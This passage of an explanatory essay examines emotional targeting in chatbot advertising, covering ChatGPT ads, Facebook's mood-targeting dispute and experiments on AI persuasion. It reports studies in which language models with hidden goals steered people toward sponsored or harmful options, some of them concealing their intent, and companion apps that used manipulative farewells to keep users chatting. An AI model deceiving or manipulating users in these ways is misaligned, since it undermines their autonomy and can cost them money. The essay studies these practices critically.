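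The last step is to measure the result. Code on the advertiser's website reports a purchase or sign-up, and OpenAI's system attributes it to an earlier click or view. The system can learn from these attributions, but establishing that the advertisement caused the purchase takes an experiment.

### An optimiser that never names an emotion

Emotional targeting is easy to recognise when an advertiser selects "anxious" from a menu and the platform shows its advertisement to people with that label. An auditor can find the menu. OpenAI's guides don't describe such a menu, but an optimiser, which is software that adjusts delivery to get more of a chosen result, can reach many of the same people without one.

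In OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, the advertiser chooses a result, such as a purchase or a submitted form, and sets the most it would bid for one. The system predicts how likely that result is and uses the prediction to work out a bid in the auction. OpenAI does not give the formula there, but the simplest version is

bid = p × B

where p is the predicted chance of the result and B is the advertiser's maximum. Suppose a lender will bid up to $50 for a loan application. In an afternoon chat about household budgets, p is 0.5% and the bid is 25 cents. In a worried chat late at night, p is 1.5% and the bid is 75 cents. If a meal-kit company bids 40 cents in both, and the advertisements are equally relevant, the afternoon user sees meal kits and the worried one sees a loan.

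Nobody in this example asked to target anxious people, and no database contains the word "anxious". The two chats differ in hour and vocabulary, and a model trained on past results can use either difference to predict applications. The pattern takes little data to find. A thousand showings in each kind of chat would produce about 5 applications in one and 15 in the other. If the kind of chat made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise only about one time in 25. A large platform has far more than a thousand showings, although a system that compares thousands of features at once needs more evidence to separate real patterns from chance.

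OpenAI does not publish the inputs to its predictor, so the example shows what this kind of system can do and is not a documented practice at OpenAI. An auditor with inside access could check for it by scoring a sample of conversations for distress and plotting how often loan advertisements appear at each level. If the rate rises with distress among people who ask about the same subject, the optimiser targets distressed users, whether or not its designers intended it to.

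Timing works the same way. According to OpenAI's campaign guide, advertisers can set a budget and start and end dates, and spending may be uneven within a day. The guide describes no setting for the hour of the day. If conversations at 1:40 a.m. lead to more sales, the optimiser can spend more of the budget then without anyone scheduling it.

### Prices and retention offers

A person's state can affect how much an advertiser pays for their attention, as the 25-cent and 75-cent bids illustrate. But OpenAI's campaign guides describe no setting that changes the price a shopper pays, which the seller sets on its own website after the click.

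An advertiser can still learn something about a user from a click. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* guide for advertisers, a company can add fixed tracking codes to its links. If the lender gives "Rent due before payday?" its own code, a visitor who arrives with that code has probably been discussing rent. The lender could then quote that visitor a different interest rate, even though OpenAI has shared no conversation. Ordinary advertising tools make this possible, but OpenAI's guides do not describe anyone using them to set prices.

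FTC staff reported in January 2025 that retailers could tailor prices using details as fine as a shopper's mouse movements. This finding is about behaviour, and is far from proof that a shop has inferred a customer's anxiety and charged more because of it. Customers of the cash-advance app Cleo revealed their own urgency by paying extra for speed, so the company didn't need to infer it. An auditor who suspects emotional pricing would have to compare quotes for the same product, at the same time, for customers who differ only in their apparent emotional state.

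Retention offers could accidentally make prices depend on people's emotional states. A subscription company can train a model to predict cancellations and offer discounts only to people who seem likely to leave. Suppose a frustrated subscriber has a 40% chance of cancelling and gets a month at $10, while a lonely subscriber who talks to the chatbot every night has a 2% chance and pays the full $20. The lonely subscriber pays more because they are attached to the chatbot, even though the system's only stated aim was to reduce cancellations.

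ChatGPT has a retention prompt that needs no emotion inference. Free users can turn off advertisements in exchange for fewer messages and tools. When they reach a limit, a banner may invite them to upgrade or turn advertisements back on. The tenant could see this banner halfway through drafting a message to the landlord. A message count triggers it, but people who badly need to continue are the most likely to accept. An assessor should therefore check when such prompts appear as well as what triggers them.

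### Moods by name: Facebook and others

The best-known dispute over selling access to moods began in 2017, when *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document. SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017) describes 23 pages marked "Confidential: Internal Only", which Facebook confirmed were real. The document reportedly explained how the company could use posts, pictures, interactions and internet activity to work out when young people felt "stressed" or "worthless", and referred to "moments when young people need a confidence boost". According to SFist (2017), two Australian Facebook executives wrote it, reportedly as part of a pitch to a major bank. SFist and SiliconANGLE mention people as young as 14, while RNZ's *Is Facebook selling information about your mood to advertisers?* (2017) describes Australians and New Zealanders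 averaging between 16 and 26.

In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook called the story misleading and wrote that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said that a researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had ever used it to target advertisements. It acknowledged that it had shared the research with an advertiser and that the work had bypassed its review process. In both accounts, Facebook analysed young people's emotions and showed an advertiser the results. The accounts differ on whether any advertiser could act on them.

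Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy who left Facebook in 2017, alleged in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). She said that if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, the company treated it as a good time to sell her a beauty product. In written answers, she said that such targeting was widespread throughout her years there and combined users' activity with information from data brokers (Wynn-Williams, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, 2025).

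She worked closely with senior executives, which makes her a serious witness to what they knew and discussed. But her written answers do not identify any campaign that used a teenager's mood. They cite a 2016 guide on how brands could "tap into emotions", which shows that Facebook marketed emotional insight, and a patent application on inferring personality traits such as emotional stability, which shows an interest in that capability. Emotional stability is a lasting trait, so inferring it would not reveal that a girl felt bad on a particular afternoon.

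Meta, Facebook's parent company, described her testimony as "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", according to CBS News' *Meta whistleblower tells senators Facebook worked "hand in glove" with Chinese government*. It was responding to her opening statement, which was mainly about China. On emotional targeting, Meta has pointed to its 2017 denial, according to Grassley (2025). Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, published internal messages that complicate that denial. In one exchange about the story in *The Australian*, Joel Kaplan, then a vice-president, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it did not target "on the basis of insecurity or how someone is feeling". Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." In another thread, an employee wrote that there was "some level" of behavioural targeting.

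Grassley considers the 2017 statement misleading. The messages are weaker evidence than an admission, since being unable to rule something out differs from knowing that it happens. But they fit the problem with optimisers, because Facebook could truthfully have said that it offered no tool for choosing sad teenagers even if it could not tell whether its delivery system had learned to find them. By September 2025, senators were complaining that Meta had not fully answered Grassley, though Meta had not questioned the accuracy of the records, according to Capitol Releases. Grassley was still asking for a full response in July 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026).

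Publishers and music services have been more open about selling advertising based on mood, but usually the mood of the content. In 2018 The New York Times began to offer ad placements based on the feelings its software predicted an article would evoke, and Spotify has sold advertising based on the mood of a playlist. Neither method requires a judgement about how a particular person feels, although playing songs about heartbreak every night is a fairly strong sign of the listener's mood.

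Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. These advertisements appear away from the chat, so a rule against advertising beside sensitive conversations would do little to protect users. Protection depends on which conversations Meta uses to build a user's profile. Meta has said it does not use subjects such as health, religion or political views for advertising, but its examples do not include debt or loneliness.

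### Withholding advertisements from vulnerable people

OpenAI's advertising policy of 20 November 2026 excludes advertisements from conversations that reveal a real person's emotional vulnerability or serious instability, including grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship. It also excludes them from conversations that show significant mental distress or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, such as exclusive attachment or using it in place of human support. OpenAI considers whether the subject is central to the conversation and whether somebody has disclosed a sensitive situation, so an advertisement may still appear after a passing reference. Presenting the problem as fiction does not automatically make advertising acceptable.

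A company could not apply this policy with a list of forbidden words, because a florist who wants wording for condolence cards uses much of the same vocabulary as a grieving widow who cannot face the funeral. Emotional dependence is even harder to detect. A single conversation rarely shows whether a chatbot has displaced someone's friends, so the company would probably have to follow the user over time to detect it reliably. Ad suppression therefore needs an inference of vulnerability at least as sensitive as the one an exploitative advertiser would want.

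How a company stores and shares a safety filter's inference about a user matters as much as the inference's accuracy. A score that stays in the filter and soon expires does little besides protect the user. But if the company stores the score with the user's account, and the system that predicts purchases can read it, the score becomes an input for targeting. OpenAI's policy does not explain how long the company keeps these scores or which other systems can use them, so an assessor should ask about both.

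The optimiser can also compound the filter's errors by showing some advertisements more often in the conversations the filter missed. Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations involve serious financial hardship, and the filter catches 80% of them but wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. Advertisements can then appear in 100 hardship conversations and 9,025 ordinary ones, so hardship conversations make up 1.1% of the total. Now suppose a lender's optimiser wins the advertising space in 10% of the ordinary conversations and 40% of the hardship ones, because people in hardship are more likely to apply. The lender's advertisement appears in about 903 ordinary conversations and 40 hardship ones, so people in serious hardship make up 4.2% of its audience. An error rate averaged over all advertisements would hide this, so the assessor needs a separate rate for loan advertisements.

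Until April 2026, OpenAI blocked advertisements from all conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. It then replaced the block with what it called a more precise approach, which still excludes sensitive conversations. Blocking by subject loses revenue and withholds harmless advertisements from people comparing savings accounts, but it requires little judgement about the person. Under the newer rule, the system has to distinguish someone comparing mortgages from someone about to lose a home.

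The tenant is a borderline case. "Rent is due Friday and I can't sleep" might count as housing instability or as a passing reference, and a question about how many days late rent can be is even weaker evidence of hardship. If the filter allows advertisements in the conversation, the content rules determine which ones can appear. OpenAI may approve a lender, but it prohibits advertisements for debt settlement and debt assistance, and all advertisements from government bodies, including information about public services. The tenant could therefore see an advertisement for a new loan but not for a city's rent-relief scheme. There are reasons for caution about the debt industry, and the chatbot's answer can still mention rent assistance.

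OpenAI's advertising policy bans health advertisements that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions". Its section on financial services has no matching clause, though a general rule against scams covers advertisements that exploit users to obtain money. OpenAI expects some failures and lets users report them. Users can see and document an advertisement that appears under a message about eviction, but nobody outside the company can see whether its filter works less well for people who write in a flat tone.

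### The dispute over ChatGPT's advertisements

Eighteen days before testing began, Markey (2026), a US senator, asked OpenAI whether a person who discussed a crisis with ChatGPT might later see advertisements informed by that conversation, even if none appeared during it. He called this "not only possible but predictable". He also asked about data from outside ChatGPT, payments that might influence the model's recommendations, and whether OpenAI had tested for manipulation. He acknowledged that the company had announced important safeguards.

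OpenAI has since answered some of these questions. According to the company, advertisements run on systems separate from the chat model, and advertisers cannot shape or rank its answers. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the advertisement shown below its reply. Advertisers receive only totals and cannot see chats or memories. Temporary chats carry no advertisements. Users can see why an advertisement appeared and can delete their advertising data, which OpenAI then removes from its servers within 30 days.

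These assurances deal well with the risks of a biased answer and a leaked conversation. They do less about the risk in the rent example, because OpenAI itself matches advertisements to chats, so an advertiser can benefit from a chat without reading it. The help page rules out advertisements near sensitive subjects but allows past chats and memories to inform later advertisements, and it does not specify whether sensitive chats are exempt. Suppose the tenant describes a crisis on Monday, sees no advertisement, and asks for cheap dinner ideas on Wednesday. The remembered worry about rent could then lead to a loan advertisement beneath a recipe. An outsider could test for this with two accounts that differ only in Monday's conversation.

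Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the week the test began and explained her reasons in The New York Times. She argued that people had confided their medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs to ChatGPT partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She warned that advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand. She did not object to advertising in itself, and accepted that AI is expensive to run. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles but thought the revenue would create pressure to weaken those principles later.

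Hitzig forecasts the effect of incentives and does not allege misuse. The record since then is mixed. Two months after she left, OpenAI opened medical, legal and financial advice to advertising by default, which is the direction she predicted, but in November it set out the exclusions for vulnerable users in more detail. The commercial pressure is large. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions* reports that OpenAI hopes for more than $100 billion in annual advertising revenue by 2030 and that advertisers initially had to commit at least $200,000. The minimum in the United States is now $25 a day, so OpenAI has many more advertisers to check.

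The industry argues first that advertising supports access, because it helps to fund the free plan for the many ChatGPT users who could not or would not pay. OpenAI also argues that context makes advertisements more useful. Someone researching recipes may welcome an offer of meal kits or grocery delivery, and a conversation describes what they want more fully than a few search terms do. Both arguments have merit. A person with a broken boiler would probably rather see an advertisement for a local engineer than a random one.

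But nearly all of that usefulness comes from knowing the subject. The meal-kit company needs to know that the user wants dinner, and the engineer that the problem is the boiler. Mood occasionally helps too, since an exhausted parent might prefer a ready meal to a recipe, but the parent can say so. A company could therefore bar its optimiser from favouring distressed users and keep most of the benefit. It would lose mainly the sales that depended on the distress, and only the company can measure how much money those bring in.

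Among OpenAI's competitors, Anthropic keeps Claude free of advertising because, it says, advertising creates an incentive to prolong conversations. In December 2025, Google denied a report that it had told clients to expect advertisements in Gemini in 2026, as Markey noted in a parallel letter to Anthropic. OpenAI's more expensive plans have no advertisements. People who are short of money are less likely to buy these plans, so the users who see advertisements probably include a larger share of people whom a loan offer could hurt. OpenAI's free option without advertisements helps them but allows fewer messages.

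## Measuring whether the system changes what people do

A lender's campaign report might credit a ChatGPT advertisement with 30 loan applications for every 1,000 worried people who saw it. If 22 of those people would have applied anyway, the advertisement caused only eight applications. The platform can't detect this by matching sales to clicks, because people already looking for a loan are the most likely to click. Measuring the advertisement's effect requires withholding it from a randomly chosen group and comparing their application rate with that of people who were shown it.

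Claims about emotional selling often combine three different effects. If Y is the share of people who buy, they are:

- **Selling:** Y with a standard offer, minus Y with no offer.
- **Tailoring:** Y with an offer fitted to lasting facts about the person, such as personality or interests, minus Y with a standard offer.
- **Using the state:** Y with an offer that also responds to how the person seems to feel at that moment, minus Y with an offer fitted only to the lasting facts.

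Evidence that a system changes what people do does not show that inferring their emotions contributes to the change. A chatbot could be very good at selling loans even if detecting that a tenant is anxious does nothing to increase its sales.

### Steering a choice between products

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports two experiments that Francesco Salvi and two colleagues at Princeton ran in early 2026. In them, 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read ebooks each chose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a shopping chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

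| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of taking $1 | Change in that share after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | 38% | −5.2 points |
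| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | 39% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38% | about −5 points |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade added 34 percentage points. The software chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no better or more suitable than the others, and the chatbot's behaviour must explain the increase. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

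The models praised the sponsored books and also played down the others. They attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Conversations with more of these caveats, or with duller descriptions of the alternatives, were the most likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. Still, it suggests that a chatbot could promote a lender to the tenant without praising the loan, for example by mentioning in passing that landlords can be slow to agree to payment plans.

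When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, the descriptions became more even and fewer people chose sponsored books, but the share was still well above that in either group without persuasion. Most people in all three persuasion groups failed to identify the promoted books, mainly because they didn't notice any bias. In the group whose chatbot was not told to hide its intent, only 22% reported bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

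After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their books at least as often as the others, which the researchers interpret as genuine conviction. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the main persuasion group, the share who kept the book fell by 5.2 points, equivalent to about one in seven of those who had kept it, compared with about one in 28 in the search group.

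The evidence that people were convinced is weak, though. The average book cost $7.40, yet more than 60% of people in every group preferred a dollar. Most participants evidently did not care much which book they had, and people are easier to steer when they do not care. The experiment also tested only which book people chose, not whether they would spend money they had planned to keep. It is better evidence that a chatbot could influence which lender a tenant chooses after deciding to borrow than that it could persuade someone to take out a loan they did not want.

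The 61.2% figure does not apply to ChatGPT's current ads either, since OpenAI says it keeps them separate from the chatbot's answers. The neutral chatbot that showed sponsored books first is a closer comparison, although its promotions appeared within the recommendations rather than below them.

### What labels and warnings change

The group with labels knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some books, and every promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label. The share who chose a promoted book was 5.7 percentage points lower than without the labels, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval, adjusted for the number of comparisons, runs from a 15.2-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The labels might therefore have a useful effect that is too small to detect reliably in an experiment of this size, but they are very unlikely to offset the 34-point increase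 from persuasion.

Surprisingly, detection accuracy reached only 35.1% when the labels were in plain sight. The researchers suggest that people noticed the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion did not count as bias. The models promoted the sponsored books no less when labels were present, and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

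Disclosure can also affect how people feel about a chatbot. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Tang and colleagues of personalised advertisements inside chatbot replies. People often failed to notice the advertisements when they were not disclosed, but disclosure made people trust the chatbot less and find the advertisements more intrusive. A company could therefore lose some goodwill by labelling advertisements, even if the label doesn't change what many customers choose.

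These labels disclosed that somebody had paid for the promotion. A notice such as "we chose this offer because you seemed worried about money" would give the tenant very different information, and the book experiment does not show how people would react to it.

### Advice with a hidden goal

In 2025 Sahand Sabour and colleagues published *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict, with AI agents. One agent was designed to help the user. Another had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a harmful option, and a third had a similar goal and a set of explicit psychological tactics.

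| Agent | Moved towards the harmful option: financial | Moved towards the harmful option: emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The hidden goal raised the rate by 26 to 30 percentage points. Giving the model a list of tactics added nothing, perhaps because it could already persuade people without one. The estimates are imprecise because the 233 participants were divided between three agents, and a change in how someone rates an option may not change what they spend. But the trial extends the finding about books to choices that could hurt people. It also suggests that a prompt can be as effective as one that lists tactics even if it doesn't mention emotions or manipulation, provided that it gives the model the wrong goal.

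### Fitting the message to the person

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from field experiments on Facebook that Sandra Matz and three co-authors reported in 2017. The experiments reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers used people's Likes to estimate how extraverted or open to experience they were, then showed them advertisements that did or did not suit that trait. Advertisements that suited the trait brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases.

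The percentage increases are large, but few people bought anything. One campaign, for a beauty retailer, reached about 3.1 million people and led to about 390 purchases, or roughly 12 per 100,000 people. If half of them saw a matching advertisement and it increased purchases by 50%, about 15 per 100,000 would have bought something in that half, compared with 10 per 100,000 in the other. A retailer might welcome the extra sales, since the tailoring costs little. But only about one in 20,000 people who saw the matching advertisement would have bought something because of the match.

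Researchers also dispute what caused the difference. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook had not assigned people to advertisements at random. Its optimiser chose who saw each advertisement within each audience, so people who saw a matching advertisement may have differed from those who saw a mismatched one. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. The objection is serious because an optimiser can make an advertisement look persuasive by finding people who already wanted the product. Researchers can avoid the problem by controlling who sees which advertisement.

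Language models have since made tailored messages easy to write. In four studies published in 2024, Matz and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to a psychological profile influenced people more than untailored ones. Meguellati and colleagues cite other research that found smaller effects. In work by Argyle and colleagues, personalisation added only modestly to a well-written general message, and in work by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring political messages to the audience brought limited gains on average.

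Meguellati and colleagues ran two experiments comparing advertisements written by AI with those written by humans. In the first, 400 people judged advertisements written for people high in openness or neuroticism (a lasting tendency towards negative emotions such as worry). The AI's advertisements won 51.1% of the choices, effectively a tie. In the second, 800 people compared advertisements based on general principles of persuasion, such as expert authority or scarcity. The AI's advertisements won 59.1% of the choices, and were still preferred after an adjustment for people's dislike of advertisements they recognised as AI-written.

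Neither experiment measures what tailoring adds, because both versions of each advertisement had the same target. Participants also only chose the advertisement they preferred, which is weak evidence that they would buy the product. The results mainly show that a seller can now produce many competent versions of an advertisement without an agency, including some written for anxious people.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly and produced a dataset called PUPPET. The researchers asked 1,035 people to discuss an everyday problem about a subject such as money, health or relationships with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each person rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers gave the model a harmful hidden goal, a beneficial one or none, and varied whether it could use a detailed profile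 of the person, including age, income, personality, moral values and life goals.

| Hidden goal | Average change in belief, general replies | Average change in belief, personalised replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful to the user | +9.70 | +10.38 |
| Good for the user | −2.77 | −0.36 |
| None | +3.45 | −0.50 |

In the rows with a hidden goal, a positive number means that people moved towards it. Beliefs moved about 10 points towards harmful goals and almost not at all towards beneficial ones. This does not establish that models argue better for harmful goals. Shen and colleagues point out that people may already have agreed with the beneficial positions, which left little room to move. Some of the difference could also arise because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer a second time.

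The profile made no significant difference. When the goal was harmful, it was associated with an extra 0.68 points, plus or minus about 5, so a large benefit from personalisation is unlikely but a small one is possible. This fits the more cautious research on tailoring. A person who describes a problem over several messages already gives the model much of the useful information, so a personality score may add little.

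PUPPET cannot show whether responding to a person's mood contributed to the 10-point change, because every version of the prompt told the model to attune to the user's emotional state, even the versions with no hidden goal and those that told the model not to use what it knew about the user.

### Why counting tactics does not measure influence

Shen and colleagues compared earlier methods for detecting manipulation with the belief changes in their data and found that none tracked those changes well. Software can already search transcripts for tactics such as guilt, flattery or false urgency, and estimating influence this way would be much cheaper than running experiments. But the number of recognisable tactics in a conversation could be a poor guide to whether it changed the user's mind.

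Part of the problem is that people disagree on what counts as a tactic. Two trained annotators gave the same label to only 55% of the replies they both examined. They agreed more often on whether the model was pursuing a hidden goal, which may be more useful to look for.

Another part of the difficulty is that chatbots use persuasive techniques almost all the time. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) tested five models in simulated conversations based on questions from Reddit. Even without instructions to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique. Most of this was harmless by ordinary standards, since "appeal to logic" counts as a technique and appeared in 69% of the replies. A detector of these techniques would flag nearly every reply, so it would not help find the harmful ones. The book experiment had the same problem, because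 glowing praise for sponsored books was so common that it did not distinguish the conversations that worked from those that did not.

Replies also varied with the subject of the conversation, with encouragement appearing in 53% of those about mental health but only 20% overall. Poungpeth and colleagues used simulated users, so their results don't measure the effect on people. But they complicate experiments, because a supposedly neutral chatbot may already change its approach when someone sounds distressed.

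Shen and colleagues had more success when they gave language models the transcript and the person's first rating and asked the models to predict the second rating. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions explained about 15% to 21% of the variation. The predictions might help an assessor choose which conversations to examine first, but they are too imprecise to establish that a particular user changed their mind. Some models also consistently overestimated the change, while GPT-4o underestimated it.

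### Keeping people who have said goodbye

Companion apps provide experimental evidence about one emotional moment, when the user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users explicitly said goodbye, rather than just closing the app, in 12% to 23% of conversations on three systems, and more often in long ones. If a company earns money from the time users spend on its app, a farewell gives it a last chance to keep them there.

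To find out what companies do with that chance, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, had none, which brings the share across all six apps to 31%.

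The audit shows how the apps behaved but not whether company staff designed the replies. A model trained on fiction and human conversation could produce a clingy goodbye without being instructed to, although a company that measures how long people use its app would have little reason to remove it.

An experiment tested whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting. The researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to 10 more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

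| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

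All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's headline figure, up to 14 times more engagement, comes from the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply. It looks large partly because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost no messages. Time spent rose about sixfold, which amounted to 82 seconds.

People continued the conversation out of curiosity, anger or politeness, not enjoyment. The "one more thing" reply made them curious, and in a sample of conversations that continued after it, every participant showed interest in what the chatbot, Jessie, had to say. The other replies made people angry, which led them to send more messages without staying much longer, often to correct or rebuke the chatbot. Many people were just being polite. Of those who continued after any of the manipulative replies, 75% repeated that they wanted to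 leave.

People who read replies that pleaded with users or tried to restrain them from leaving saw the app as more manipulative, and were much more likely to intend to leave it and to criticise it to others. The "one more thing" reply, which appeals to curiosity, also struck people as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not significantly increase their intention to leave. De Freitas and colleagues therefore found that the most effective tactic was also among the safest for the company. A company that relies on complaints and cancellations to detect manipulation would probably remove the pleading and keep the "one more thing" reply.

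The experiment has limits. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone going to bed. The people who said they intended to stop using the app had only read a short exchange with a fictional company's chatbot. A third experiment found that the hook worked equally well after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation, so it does not seem to need an established attachment, but it is unclear what happens when the same hook appears every night for months.

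These replies exploit people saying they are about to leave. When the tenant writes "thanks, going to bed", the app only has to recognise a goodbye. The researchers did this in their own data with a list of 60 common expressions. Jessie sent the same reply to cheerful, bored and lonely people, so the results show that emotional language can change behaviour at a particular moment, but not that a system gains anything by detecting how someone feels.

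### What the state itself might add

None of the experiments described here randomly assigned people to sellers that did or did not use their inferred state. They therefore did not test the claim that emotional targeting depends on, which is that acting on a person's momentary state sells more than making the same offer regardless of that state.

The result could go either way. An anxious person might accept a loan offer because it promises quick relief, or might be too distracted to read it. People may also resent an offer that seems based on how they feel, as they resented the pleading chatbot. PUPPET gives some reason to expect a small effect, since detailed profiles added little. But a profile describes what someone is usually like, and how they feel when they see the offer could matter more.

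In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people discuss a charity with one of eight chatbots, which differed in how optimistic, authoritative and emotional they sounded. The chatbot's overall personality did not affect donation decisions. People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse and trusted it less, yet tended to donate more. This hints that a chatbot could profit by lowering someone's mood. Even if the tendency is real, creating a mood is different from detecting one that already exists, and a charity appeal involves sadness in a way that most products do not.

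It is also easy to mistake a state that predicts sales for one that makes selling more effective. Suppose a lender collects these results, in which everyone has asked about money:

| | Apply without the advertisement | Apply with the advertisement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious people | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.5 points |
| Other people | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.8 points |

Anxious people are three times as likely as other people to apply after seeing the advertisement, so an optimiser that maximises applications would favour them. But most of the anxious applicants would have applied anyway, and the advertisement causes more of the other people to apply. A lender that paid for each application would waste much of its money, while the platform would still report a successful campaign.

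The harm done by a loan advertisement shown to anxious people depends on whether they would have borrowed without it. If they would have, the advertisement mainly affects which lender they use, which can still hurt them if that lender is more expensive. If the advertisement causes them to borrow, the harm includes the whole debt. Sales figures alone are not enough to tell these cases apart, however precise they are.

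### An experiment that would test it

The decisive test compares two sellers that differ only in whether they can act on the inferred emotional state. A university could run it with a harmless product, such as a $4 planner, that participants could buy with their earnings. Testing real loans on distressed people would be hard to justify.

Participants would first discuss a problem of their own with a chatbot, and a detector would score every conversation for anxiety. The software would then randomly assign each person to one of five arms. At the end, everyone would visit the same small online shop, so that people who had seen no offer could still buy the planner.

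| Arm | What appears below the chatbot's answer | What the arm helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | Nothing | What people buy anyway |
| Standard offer | An offer that suits the subject of the conversation | Whether selling works |
| Personal offer | The same, with wording that suits interests and personality traits from a questionnaire | Whether tailoring adds anything |
| State offer | The personal offer, which switches to wording for anxious people if the detector flags the user | Whether acting on the inferred state adds anything |
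| Anxious wording for everyone | The personal offer with the anxious wording, whatever the score | Whether that wording simply sells better to everybody |

The last arm matters because calm people might also buy more planners when they see "Stop lying awake over bills" than when they see "Plan your month". In that case the company's gain would come from the better slogan, and the detector would be useless.

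The chatbot should finish its answer before the software selects an offer. Otherwise the model might respond to the person's anxiety in every arm, as chatbots do even without being told to, and hide the effect the experiment is meant to measure. To test timing instead of wording, the researchers could use one offer and show it either when the score is high or at a random point in the conversation.

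The main outcome would be whether the person buys the planner with their own money, since intentions and ratings are poor substitutes. A week later, the researchers should also offer a full refund, once before explaining the experiment and again afterwards. Suppose the state offer raises purchases from 10% to 14% but also raises refunds from 1% to 5%. The extra refunds would equal the extra sales, suggesting regret that the seller's first report would miss. People who ask for a refund after the explanation may be annoyed at the method more than dissatisfied with the planner.

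Only a random subset of participants should rate their mood before the offer appears, because asking everyone could draw attention to their feelings and change how they respond. These ratings would show whether the effect depends on real anxiety or only on the detector's score. An ethics board would need to approve the deception. Anyone who showed signs of a crisis should leave the experiment and get help.

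The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two purchase rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. For rates of 50% and 60%, this gives 385, close to the 400 per arm that the book experiment used to detect a difference of 10 points. The effect of using an inferred state is likely to be much smaller, partly because the inference is often wrong.

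The detector in the earlier example flagged 25 of 100 users and was right about 10 of them. Suppose 10% of people buy the planner after a personal offer, and the anxious wording raises this to 14% among people who really are anxious but has no effect on anyone else.

| People compared | Personal offer | State offer | People needed in each arm |
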